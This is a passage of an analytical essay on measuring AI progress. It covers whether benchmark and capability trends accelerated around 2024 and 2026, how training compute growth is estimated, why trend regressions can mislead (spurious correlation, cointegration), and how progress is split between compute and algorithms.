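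Progress on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index accelerated regardless of how Epoch AI prepared the data. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of non-reasoning models. On individual measures, several curves that bend upward predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI did not commit to a precise growth rate. It considered a curve competitive if removing a single observation, or a tenth of the daily data, made that curve the best in at least 5% of cases. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

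WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. There may also be too little data from before reasoning models to detect a real break.

Predicting later data is a harder test than fitting past data, but Epoch AI made these predictions in hindsight. It chose its curves in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived, and nobody could have drawn a line through those models in June 2024. The three measures that sped up also cover many of the same models, and the ECI includes most of the benchmarks in the mathematics index. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics. These subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful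 attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

### How often the detector is wrong

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether its method could detect an acceleration. The paper simulated models whose capability rises steadily until a chosen date and faster after it. It gave each model random results on a quarter of the simulated benchmarks, estimated capabilities from those results, and fitted joined lines to the estimates for the best models. The method flagged an acceleration if the later slope was more than a set multiple of the earlier one.

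With moderate noise, the detector took two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

In simulations without any acceleration, the detector raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period. Even if the detector never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely when progress had doubled as when it had not. An alarm would then raise the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 72%. The paper recommends using the detector to flag cases for further investigation.

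The detector didn't raise an alarm on the real data. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below the threshold of two. A ratio this close to the threshold isn't strong evidence either way, given how often the simulations produced false alarms. The paper also calls the method ad hoc and suggests that proper time-series tests might do better.

### Whether the benchmarks changed instead

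Lewis accepts that the trend lines bend but suspects that this reflects a change in the tests rather than in the pace of progress. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In Lewis's analysis of the ECI data, these benchmarks have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. If the analyst assumes that both groups have the same discrimination, steady progress will seem to speed up when the newer benchmarks replace the older ones.

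The ECI formula estimates discrimination separately for each benchmark, so a sharper test does not distort the index by itself. Lewis's explanation therefore works only if the model has another flaw, and there are two plausible candidates. One is a penalty in the fitting procedure that pulls all the discriminations towards zero. Lewis finds that, without this penalty, the newer benchmarks are about twice as sharp as the older ones. If the correct ratio is 2 and the model uses 1.5, the model exaggerates recent gains by a third relative to earlier ones. Correcting for that would still leave a speed-up of about 1.4 times, down from 1.85.

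The other possible explanation is a change in what the index measures. If new benchmarks mostly test reasoning, they give more weight on the general scale to the skills that reasoning models are best at. A model that improved only in those skills would then appear to have improved in general. There is no simple correction, because the ECI gives each model only one number.

Lewis makes a related argument about time horizons. METR's collection combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and the longer ones probably discriminate more sharply between models, because small gains on each step multiply over many steps. METR does not fit a separate discrimination for each task, so progress could seem to speed up as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis puts this transition at an overall score of about 25%. The ECI and the time horizons might then be distorted in a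 similar way, and their agreement would not confirm that progress had accelerated.

The WeirdML result fits this explanation well, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination and shows no bend. Lewis also sees a smaller bend in the mathematics index than in the ECI, as the explanation predicts, but admits that this may be wishful thinking.

A bend caused by the transition should have appeared much earlier than METR's did. In METR's results as Epoch AI lists them, GPT-3.5 had an average score of 21% and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had 36%. The best models had thus passed the transition about 19 months before October 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 53%. Moss's item response model of METR's data gave every task its own difficulty, and the longer series still had a kink.

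*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also looked for signs that developers had trained their models for particular tests, by comparing recent benchmarks that leading developers cite in their own publications with ones they do not. Models seemed only 0.12 units more capable on the cited benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap of that size. This is evidence against an acceleration that exists only on publicised tests. But the paper compared levels of capability, not growth, and used only benchmarks from 2024 or later.

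Giving the same tests to old and new models would help to decide between the explanations. The tests would need to include easy and hard questions from both before and after 2024, and every leading model since GPT-4 would need to take all of them. If the speed-up is real, it should appear on both the newer questions and the older ones that are not yet too easy. If Lewis's explanation is right, the speed-up should shrink or disappear on the older questions. For time horizons, METR could fit separate discriminations to the short and long tasks. Tests of skills that are hard to mark automatically would also help, because the new benchmarks and recent training have both covered them poorly.

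### The date and the first reasoning models

Epoch AI's fitted trend steepens five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the fitted date is too early.

Part of the discrepancy comes from fitting two lines that have to meet. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, records among reasoning models rise by 14 points a year and records among non-reasoning models by 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at about 137 points and the non-reasoning line at about 133. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A method that allows a change of slope but no jump will therefore tend to date the change months too early, even if all of it happened in September. METR's bend in October 2024 fits the arrival of reasoning models better.

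But non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster. Their highest score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, then by 10 points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. Reasoning models cannot explain the part of the acceleration that came before September 2024. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation when models answer. Some of these changes may have helped models that it classes as non-reasoning. The end of the slow year after GPT-4 could also explain some of the acceleration.

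### Whether the pace changed again in 2026

The faster rate held at least until the summer of 2026. The ECI record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 15.0 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 was about half a point above the straight line fitted to all 13 reasoning-model records.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, led many people to ask whether a second acceleration had begun. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, which is evidence of a large jump in one field. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model can have a cybersecurity score but too few results for a general one. Epoch AI's general scores up to the start of August 2026 include none for Mythos Preview, so they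 cannot show whether it broke the wider trend.

Anthropic did calculate a general score, using its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the document Anthropic published with the model, the estimated speed-up depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the break. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The later segment in the second case lasts only about two months, so its slope mostly reflects how far one model scored above its predecessor. That period is too short to tell a jump from a lasting change of pace.

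In November 2026 METR published a longer investigation of Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This would be a second acceleration, on top of the one in 2024. It matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on a doubling of the pace, as Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

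METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Epoch AI's public scores show a similar difference. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22.4 points a year from then to Fable 5, about 1.7 times as fast. The best score from any company rose by 14.8 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from then to Fable 5, only 1.2 times as fast. Much of the apparent acceleration in Anthropic's public models therefore came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI and overtaking it.

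Unreleased models could change this conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models METR included rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matches the data well. Forecasts depend on which reading is right, because a jump adds to the lead only once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to it. Outsiders cannot settle this yet because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

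## The growth of training compute

Companies also keep much of the evidence on training compute private, but compute is a simpler quantity than capability because it is a count of operations. Researchers have been fitting trend lines to compute since 2018. Their estimates of the doubling time for recent large models have ranged from about three to ten months.

### From OpenAI's line to Epoch AI's

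OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The estimate was based on 15 systems. According to a caption quoted by the research group AI Impacts, OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough information available for an estimate. Compute grew 300,000-fold from the image classifier AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. That is 18 doublings in just over five years, so the first and last systems alone would give almost the same doubling time.

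Within two months, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth could last, but it had already stopped. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend would have produced more than ten doublings.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems going back to 1952. Each system had to advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. The selection of systems from 2020 onwards was subjective because they had had little time to collect citations. The paper divides the history into an era of slow compute growth before 2010, a "Deep Learning Era" of fast growth after it,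 and a "Large-Scale Era" that began in late 2015, when a few companies started to train models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute.

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 notable models released since 2010 and recommended summarising recent growth as four- to fivefold a year. Its latest estimate, on a page updated in November 2026, is that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

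| Source | Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
| | 72 "regular-scale" systems | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| | 16 "large-scale" systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
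| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| | Ten largest at each date | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| | Ten largest at each date, without two AlphaGo models | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| | Ten largest language models at each date | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

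### How selection moves the slope

The five rows from 2024 all come from one database, yet their growth rates range from 4.1-fold to 9.5-fold a year. Over five years, the lowest rate multiplies compute by about 1,200 and the highest by about 77,000.

The figure for language models is high because they started far below the largest systems of 2017, most of which were not language models, and caught up around 2020, about when GPT-3 appeared. After that, the largest language models grew at about the same rate as the rest of the frontier. Anyone who extends a line fitted to all language models since 2017 is assuming that the faster growth will continue even though they have already caught up. The estimate for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models is even higher, at 10.9-fold a year, but its interval runs from 4 to 63.

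The estimated growth rate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. In its earlier work, Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if its compute was far enough above the average for its time. That rule gives growth of 3.7-fold a year on the 2024 data, while counting the ten largest models at each date gives 5.3-fold. The choice of ten matters less. Epoch AI tried every number from 5 to 20, and the estimate stayed between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year.

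Two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, can also change the recent slope. They used most of their compute to simulate games of Go, and they used so much for 2017 that including them makes growth look faster before that year and slower after it. Epoch AI left them out because it considers them atypical. Including them lowers estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold a year to 3.3-fold. OpenAI's trend line had ended on one of these two systems.

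Epoch AI checked its growth rate of four- to fivefold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ operations in May 2020, to Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. The projection gives between 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra is 5 × 10²⁵. But the rate came from data that already included Gemini Ultra. In data up to GPT-3 only, training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates would have put Gemini Ultra between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a 15-fold range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

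### Whether the eras are breaks

Neither of the boundaries between the three eras came from a statistical test for a break. The one around 2010 is still fairly well supported. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months before it and 4 to 9 months after it. Sevilla and colleagues also chose the year based on the history of the field, such as the spread of training on graphics chips, rather than by searching the data for the best-fitting date. The exact year is a judgment call, since they saw no jump there and starting the era in 2012 hardly changed the results. Epoch AI has since raised the possibility that growth accelerated smoothly over the whole period.

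The evidence for a boundary in 2015 is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues first chose the large-scale systems by looking at the chart, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. They settled on requiring a system's compute, on a logarithmic scale, to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time. In a normal distribution, about 22% of points are that far above the average. Of the 79 systems since 2016, 19 (24%) met this threshold, so the size of the group is not evidence that it is a separate population. They also named 13 systems that could reasonably go in either group, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

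Their tables show how splitting a noisy series can make growth look faster. From AlexNet to the end of 2017, training compute across all their systems doubled every 3.7 months, and from then to early 2022 it doubled every 4.5 months. Over the two periods together, the doubling time was 5.7 months. Both halves can be steeper than the whole only because the first trend line ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹. Typical training runs are unlikely to have shrunk twentyfold overnight, so the drop probably reflects which systems happened to be in the sample on each side of the split.

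In 2024, Epoch AI compared growth curves with and without breaks. For all notable models since 2010, no curve with a break fit reliably better than a plain exponential. For the ten largest models at each date, a curve with a change of slope fit better in every resample of the data, but the change was a slowdown in about 2018. That evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because each new model has to beat the same few predecessors to enter the top ten, so consecutive points are not independent. There is no sign of a lasting speed-up in 2015. OpenAI's steep line and the stall that Lyzhov found are both consistent with compute for the largest models growing faster than compute for other models for a few years and then slowing.

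### Estimates in place of published figures

When a developer publishes enough detail, outsiders can estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of these estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two. Random errors of that size matter little for a trend that covers many orders of magnitude.

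The leading companies have since mostly stopped publishing these details. The values for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are Epoch AI's estimates. Outsiders have had to estimate the training compute of later models from even less information, such as what a company charges for using the model and how many chips it probably had.

Some of these guesses were too high. Willison (2025) quotes a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributed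 this to rapid progress in algorithms.

Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised a guess within hours in a discussion started by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the true figure is below 10²⁶, that guess was at least three times too high, a gap equal to about eight months of growth at the fivefold rate. Nesov also pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

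### What a growing error does to the slope

An error that grows over the years changes the slope of the trend line, unlike the constant errors in METR's human working times. If true compute grows by b doublings a year, and the estimates overstate it by a further g doublings each year, the fitted slope is b + g.

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run really quadruples every year from 2020 to 2026, and an analyst fits a line to one estimate per year. The last column compares the analyst's forecast for 2031 with the true trend's value for that year.

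| Error in the estimates | Fitted growth per year | Doubling time | Forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 6.0 months | Correct |
| Three times too high in every year | 4.0× | 6.0 months | 3 times too high |
| Growing steadily from none in 2020 to threefold in 2026 | 4.8× | 5.3 months | 7.5 times too high |
| None until 2023, then threefold | 5.1× | 5.1 months | 10.5 times too high |

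The last case most resembles what would happen if companies stopped publishing training details and outsiders then overestimated their compute. A threefold overestimate in only the last three of the seven years raises the estimated growth from fourfold to fivefold a year. The fit would still look excellent, and resampling the models would not reveal the error, because all the recent estimates share it.

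This doesn't mean that Epoch AI's fivefold rate should be fourfold, because Kaplan gave only an upper limit for one company's models, not a figure for each, and Epoch AI's line also includes models from several other companies. But choosing the largest models makes such errors worse, because a model is more likely to make the top ten if its compute is overestimated, just as it is more likely to set a capability record if it gets a lucky score.

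Secrecy can also bias the trend line downwards if the largest runs are missing from it. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. Either the growth of the largest runs has slowed or someone has trained a much larger model without disclosing its compute, and we cannot determine which from the public data.

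### Known causes and the limits they set

For all these faults, the compute series has a firmer basis than a benchmark curve. Its unit does not depend on which tasks somebody chose, and twice as many operations is twice as many at any point on the chart. (The unit is not perfectly uniform. Chips perform 8-bit arithmetic at least twice as fast as 16-bit, so a developer who switches to the cheaper format can record more operations from the same chips in the same time.)

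The growth of training compute can also be broken down into causes that people measure separately. Compute equals the money spent on a run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Together these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the fivefold rate measured directly. Some agreement is expected, since cost estimates usually use the same information about chips and training time as compute estimates, but no such check is possible for the ECI. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) finds slower growth in spending over a longer period, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

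The same arithmetic can show when a trend has to slow. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $35 million for the cost of AlphaGo Zero. After three more years on OpenAI's trend, a training run would have used about 1,500 times as much compute and cost over $50 billion at 2017 prices. Even if computing had become three times cheaper, the run would have cost about $18 billion, at a time when OpenAI's entire allowance of cloud credits from Microsoft was $500 million. In 2018, looking at budgets would have been a better guide to the next three years than extrapolating the trend.

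Longer training runs will probably be the first of today's sources of compute growth to stop contributing. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms to overtake one who started too early. On current trends, runs will reach nine months in about 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If run length then stays constant and nothing else changes, annual growth in training compute will drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, which would imply a drop to about 2.9-fold. At these lower rates, compute would grow 200- to 600-fold over five years, compared with 3,100-fold at the present rate. Developers could avoid this slowdown by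 adding chips faster. Adding chips has already been the largest single source of growth, accounting for about 40% of it in the ten largest models.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If supply keeps growing at that rate and run length stays fixed, a training run whose compute grows fivefold a year needs twice as large a share of the supply each year. A share that starts at 1% would reach 100% in less than seven years.

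Money may run short sooner. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year. This covers both training and serving customers. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring one company's costs to about $640 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expects that Anthropic and OpenAI could keep increasing their compute quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as total chip production, and the newsletter concludes that continued scaling "would require an economic transformation".

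## Regressions of capability on compute

AI companies pay for larger training runs because they expect more compute to produce better models. Training compute and benchmark scores have risen together for years, but spending and the number of researchers have risen too, so a regression of capability on either of those, or on the date, will also fit closely. Suppose that, at constant rates, capability rises by 0.55 units a year, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and compute grows fivefold a year. A regression of capability on the natural logarithm of compute will then have a slope of 0.34 (0.55 divided by ln 5), whether compute caused all of the improvement or none of it.

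### Unrelated series that look related

The statistician Udny Yule described this problem in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of marriages in England and Wales fell along with the death rate, with a correlation of 0.95, although nobody thinks church weddings caused deaths. Yule called such results nonsense correlations. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, recounts that Yule also simulated independent series and found that for some wandering series, the correlation does not seem to converge as more data are added.

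Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often the usual tests go wrong. They generated two independent random walks of 50 values each, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. A t-test at the 5% level should have found a relation about five times, but it found one about three quarters of the time. The average t-statistic, ignoring its sign, was 4.5, when it should have been about 0.8. Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold for significance should be about 11.2 instead of 2. They then added more unrelated random walks to the regression:

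| Unrelated explanatory series | False alarms | Average adjusted R² | Average Durbin–Watson statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 0.88 |

An analyst who uses compute, spending, staff numbers and data together to explain AI capability therefore runs a greater risk than one who uses compute alone.

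The last column contains the warning sign. The Durbin–Watson statistic compares each residual e with the one before it:

d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² ÷ Σeₜ²

If the residuals are independent, d is about 2. If each residual is close to the previous one, as when the data stay above the fitted line for years and then below it for years, d is close to 0. Granger and Newbold complained that economists were still publishing equations with an R² of 0.99 and a d far below 1. They held that strongly autocorrelated residuals mean the equation is wrong, however high the R².

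Collecting more data makes the false relation look stronger. In 1986 Peter Phillips proved that the t-statistic between two independent random walks grows with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data roughly doubles it. This happens because the usual formula treats every observation as new information, but each value of a random walk mostly repeats the shocks in the previous value. The R² does not shrink to zero as the sample grows, but *Illustrating spurious regressions* (2015) notes that the Durbin–Watson statistic does, so it gives a clearer warning of a false relation as the t-statistic becomes more misleading. Controlling for the date does not reliably fix the problem. *Trends versus random walks in time series analysis* (1988) shows that standard F-tests are poor at distinguishing a fixed trend from a random walk, though the Durbin–Watson statistic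 remains useful.

### Differencing and cointegration

Granger and Newbold recommended differencing, which means regressing the changes in one series on the changes in the other. The changes in a random walk are independent shocks, so the usual test works. In their simulations the false-alarm rate fell to between 2% and 10%. They also cited a regression of British consumption on the money stock and other spending from 1947 to 1962, which had an adjusted R² of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. They did not consider differencing a universal solution and advised economists to build models with levels and with changes and compare them.

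In AI data, differencing removes most of the information along with the trend. If compute grew exactly fivefold every year, its yearly changes would all be equal, and nobody could separate their effect from the effect of anything else that happens every year. Actual growth varies, but the errors in compute estimates vary too. If yearly growth typically differs from its average by a factor of 1.35, and 95% of the estimates are within a factor of two of the truth, independent errors would cause nearly three quarters of the variation in measured growth. The effect estimated by a regression on the changes would then be only about a quarter of compute's true effect.

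Robert Engle and Clive Granger published a way to test the levels directly in 1987. For capability y and the logarithm of compute x, it works as follows:

1. Test each series for a unit root. The method applies if both have one and their changes do not.
2. Fit yₜ = a + βxₜ + eₜ in levels and keep the residuals, which are the gaps between actual capability and the level that compute would predict.
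3. Run a Dickey–Fuller regression on the residuals, Δeₜ = δeₜ₋₁ + shock. The null hypothesis is δ = 0, meaning that the gap wanders without limit and the series are not cointegrated. The 5% threshold for the t-statistic is about −3.4 in a large sample, compared with −1.95 for a series observed directly, because the analyst has fitted β to the same data.
4. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, fit Δyₜ = c + γeₜ₋₁ + λΔxₜ + shock. A γ of −0.5 would mean that capability closes half of any gap in the next period.

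With fewer than 20 record-setting models, this test would have little power. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because capability depends on algorithms as well as compute. If the quality of algorithms follows its own random walk, the gap in step 2 will wander even though more compute improves models. A positive result would not establish the direction of causation, because better models also bring in revenue that pays for more compute.

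### Crediting Moore's law

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, conclude that Moore's law has been the dominant factor in AI progress over five decades. They use a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is the total computing capacity in the United States, which they calculate from investment in computers, the falling price of operations per second, and depreciation. L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is productivity. For Y they try six measures of output: AI papers, AI patents, the ratings of chess programs, a language benchmark, an image benchmark, and their own index of thousands of benchmarks.

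This design avoids the worst form of the problem because shared trends cannot inflate the exponent of 0.2. Douglas and Verstyuk took that exponent from national accounts, where about 80% of the value added by research firms goes to employees, rather than estimating it from the AI data. They fitted only the average of A for each measure.

The fit is still weak evidence for Douglas and Verstyuk's conclusion. The R² ranges from 0.66 to 0.93, on 9 to 26 observations per measure, and any unrelated series that had grown at about the right rate would have fit as well. The residuals also drift. Papers and patents mostly lie above the predicted curve in the early decades and below it in the last one, while the performance measures, especially chess, start below the curve and end above it. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that a few decades of autocorrelated yearly values are a small sample, but report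 no test for a unit root or cointegration.

Some of the drift follows from the formula. Computing capacity doubles about every two years, so K^0.2 doubles about every ten. Papers and patents also double about every ten years, so the compute term alone would account for all of their growth. But the formula also includes the number of researchers, with four times the weight of compute, and growth in that number makes the predicted curve too steep for these measures.

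The prediction is much too flat for the benchmarks, which double every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of computing has grown, noting that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. But a sixfold increase in K raises the prediction by only 43%, while a benchmark that doubles every three years grows sixteenfold over the same period. They get a better fit by letting K grow as fast as the training compute of individual milestone models, which doubled every six months, but the prediction then no longer fits the data on papers. If an analyst can choose the compute series after seeing the output, a good fit is weak evidence that compute was the cause.

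### Estimating algorithmic progress

To measure progress in algorithms, an analyst has to separate the effect of compute from everything else that changed over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with the formula

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is its algorithmic quality, which includes the quality of its data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with log F lower by Δb/k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

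The history of the best models shows only the sum of the two effects, so the paper estimates k from families of models. Each family of Meta's Llama models, for example, contains several sizes trained with the same methods and data at about the same time. Neither the date nor the algorithms can explain why the larger models in a family do better, so the slope of capability against log F within a family is an estimate of k. The table compares this approach with two alternatives from the paper's appendix.

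| Source of k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× |
| All models together, ignoring date | 0.22 | 2.7× |
| Regression on compute and date together | about 0.12 | 20× |

Pooling all the models makes k too high, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, and the regression attributes the effect of both to compute. Including the date should correct this, but compute and date are so closely correlated that separating their effects depends on the small variation in compute among models released around the same time. Since k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in k changes the result enormously.

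The family method has its own weaknesses. There were only three suitable families with four models each, all from one company. The paper treats the high figure from Llama 3.1 as suspect but keeps it for lack of a good reason to exclude it, which is partly why the range around the sixfold estimate is so wide.

Comparing individual models is even less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or nearly 250 million, in a year. A less extreme version of this problem may affect *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold per year for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with about threefold in an earlier study of pretraining. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong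 version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with extra compute. Almost any later model of similar ability will seem far more efficient than those two.

Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. On the central estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, algorithms account for 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year, or just over half. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% to 80%. Kaplan can see Anthropic's internal measurements, and the disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10²⁶ operations is relevant evidence. If capability kept rising while compute rose much less, an analyst could use that difference to separate the effects of algorithms and compute, but outsiders would need to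 know each model's compute to do the calculation.

There may also be no single correct way to divide progress between compute and algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new model design saves a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10²⁰ operations but a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If a company adopts the design and then scales up, most of the benefit comes from the combination, and we could credit it to either the design or the scaling. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a historical example. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over the older LSTM networks it replaced grows with the amount of compute.

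### Two explanations of the same history

The split between compute and algorithms matters little while everything keeps growing at its past rate. Suppose capability has risen by exactly 0.55 units a year while compute grew fivefold a year. Compute is the larger cause if we use the highest k from the Llama families, and algorithms are if we use the lowest. Both explanations fit every past year perfectly. The table shows what they imply if compute growth stops or slows to 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which the supply of AI chips has grown. The doubling times come from the paper's formula for converting capability into time horizons.

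| | Mostly compute (k = 0.20) | Mostly algorithms (k = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Past yearly gain from compute | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Past yearly gain from algorithms | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Total yearly gain so far | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Yearly gain if compute grows 2.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Yearly gain if compute stops growing | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Horizon doubling time so far | 4.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Doubling time if compute grows 2.5-fold | 5.5 months | 4.8 months |
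| Doubling time if compute stops growing | 9.9 months | 6.3 months |

After five years without any growth in compute, the two forecasts of the time horizon would differ by a factor of about 11, compared with less than 3 after five years of 2.5-fold growth. It would therefore take years of a moderate slowdown to tell which explanation was right, because the gap between the forecasts would widen each year by only a tenth of a year's progress at the current rate.

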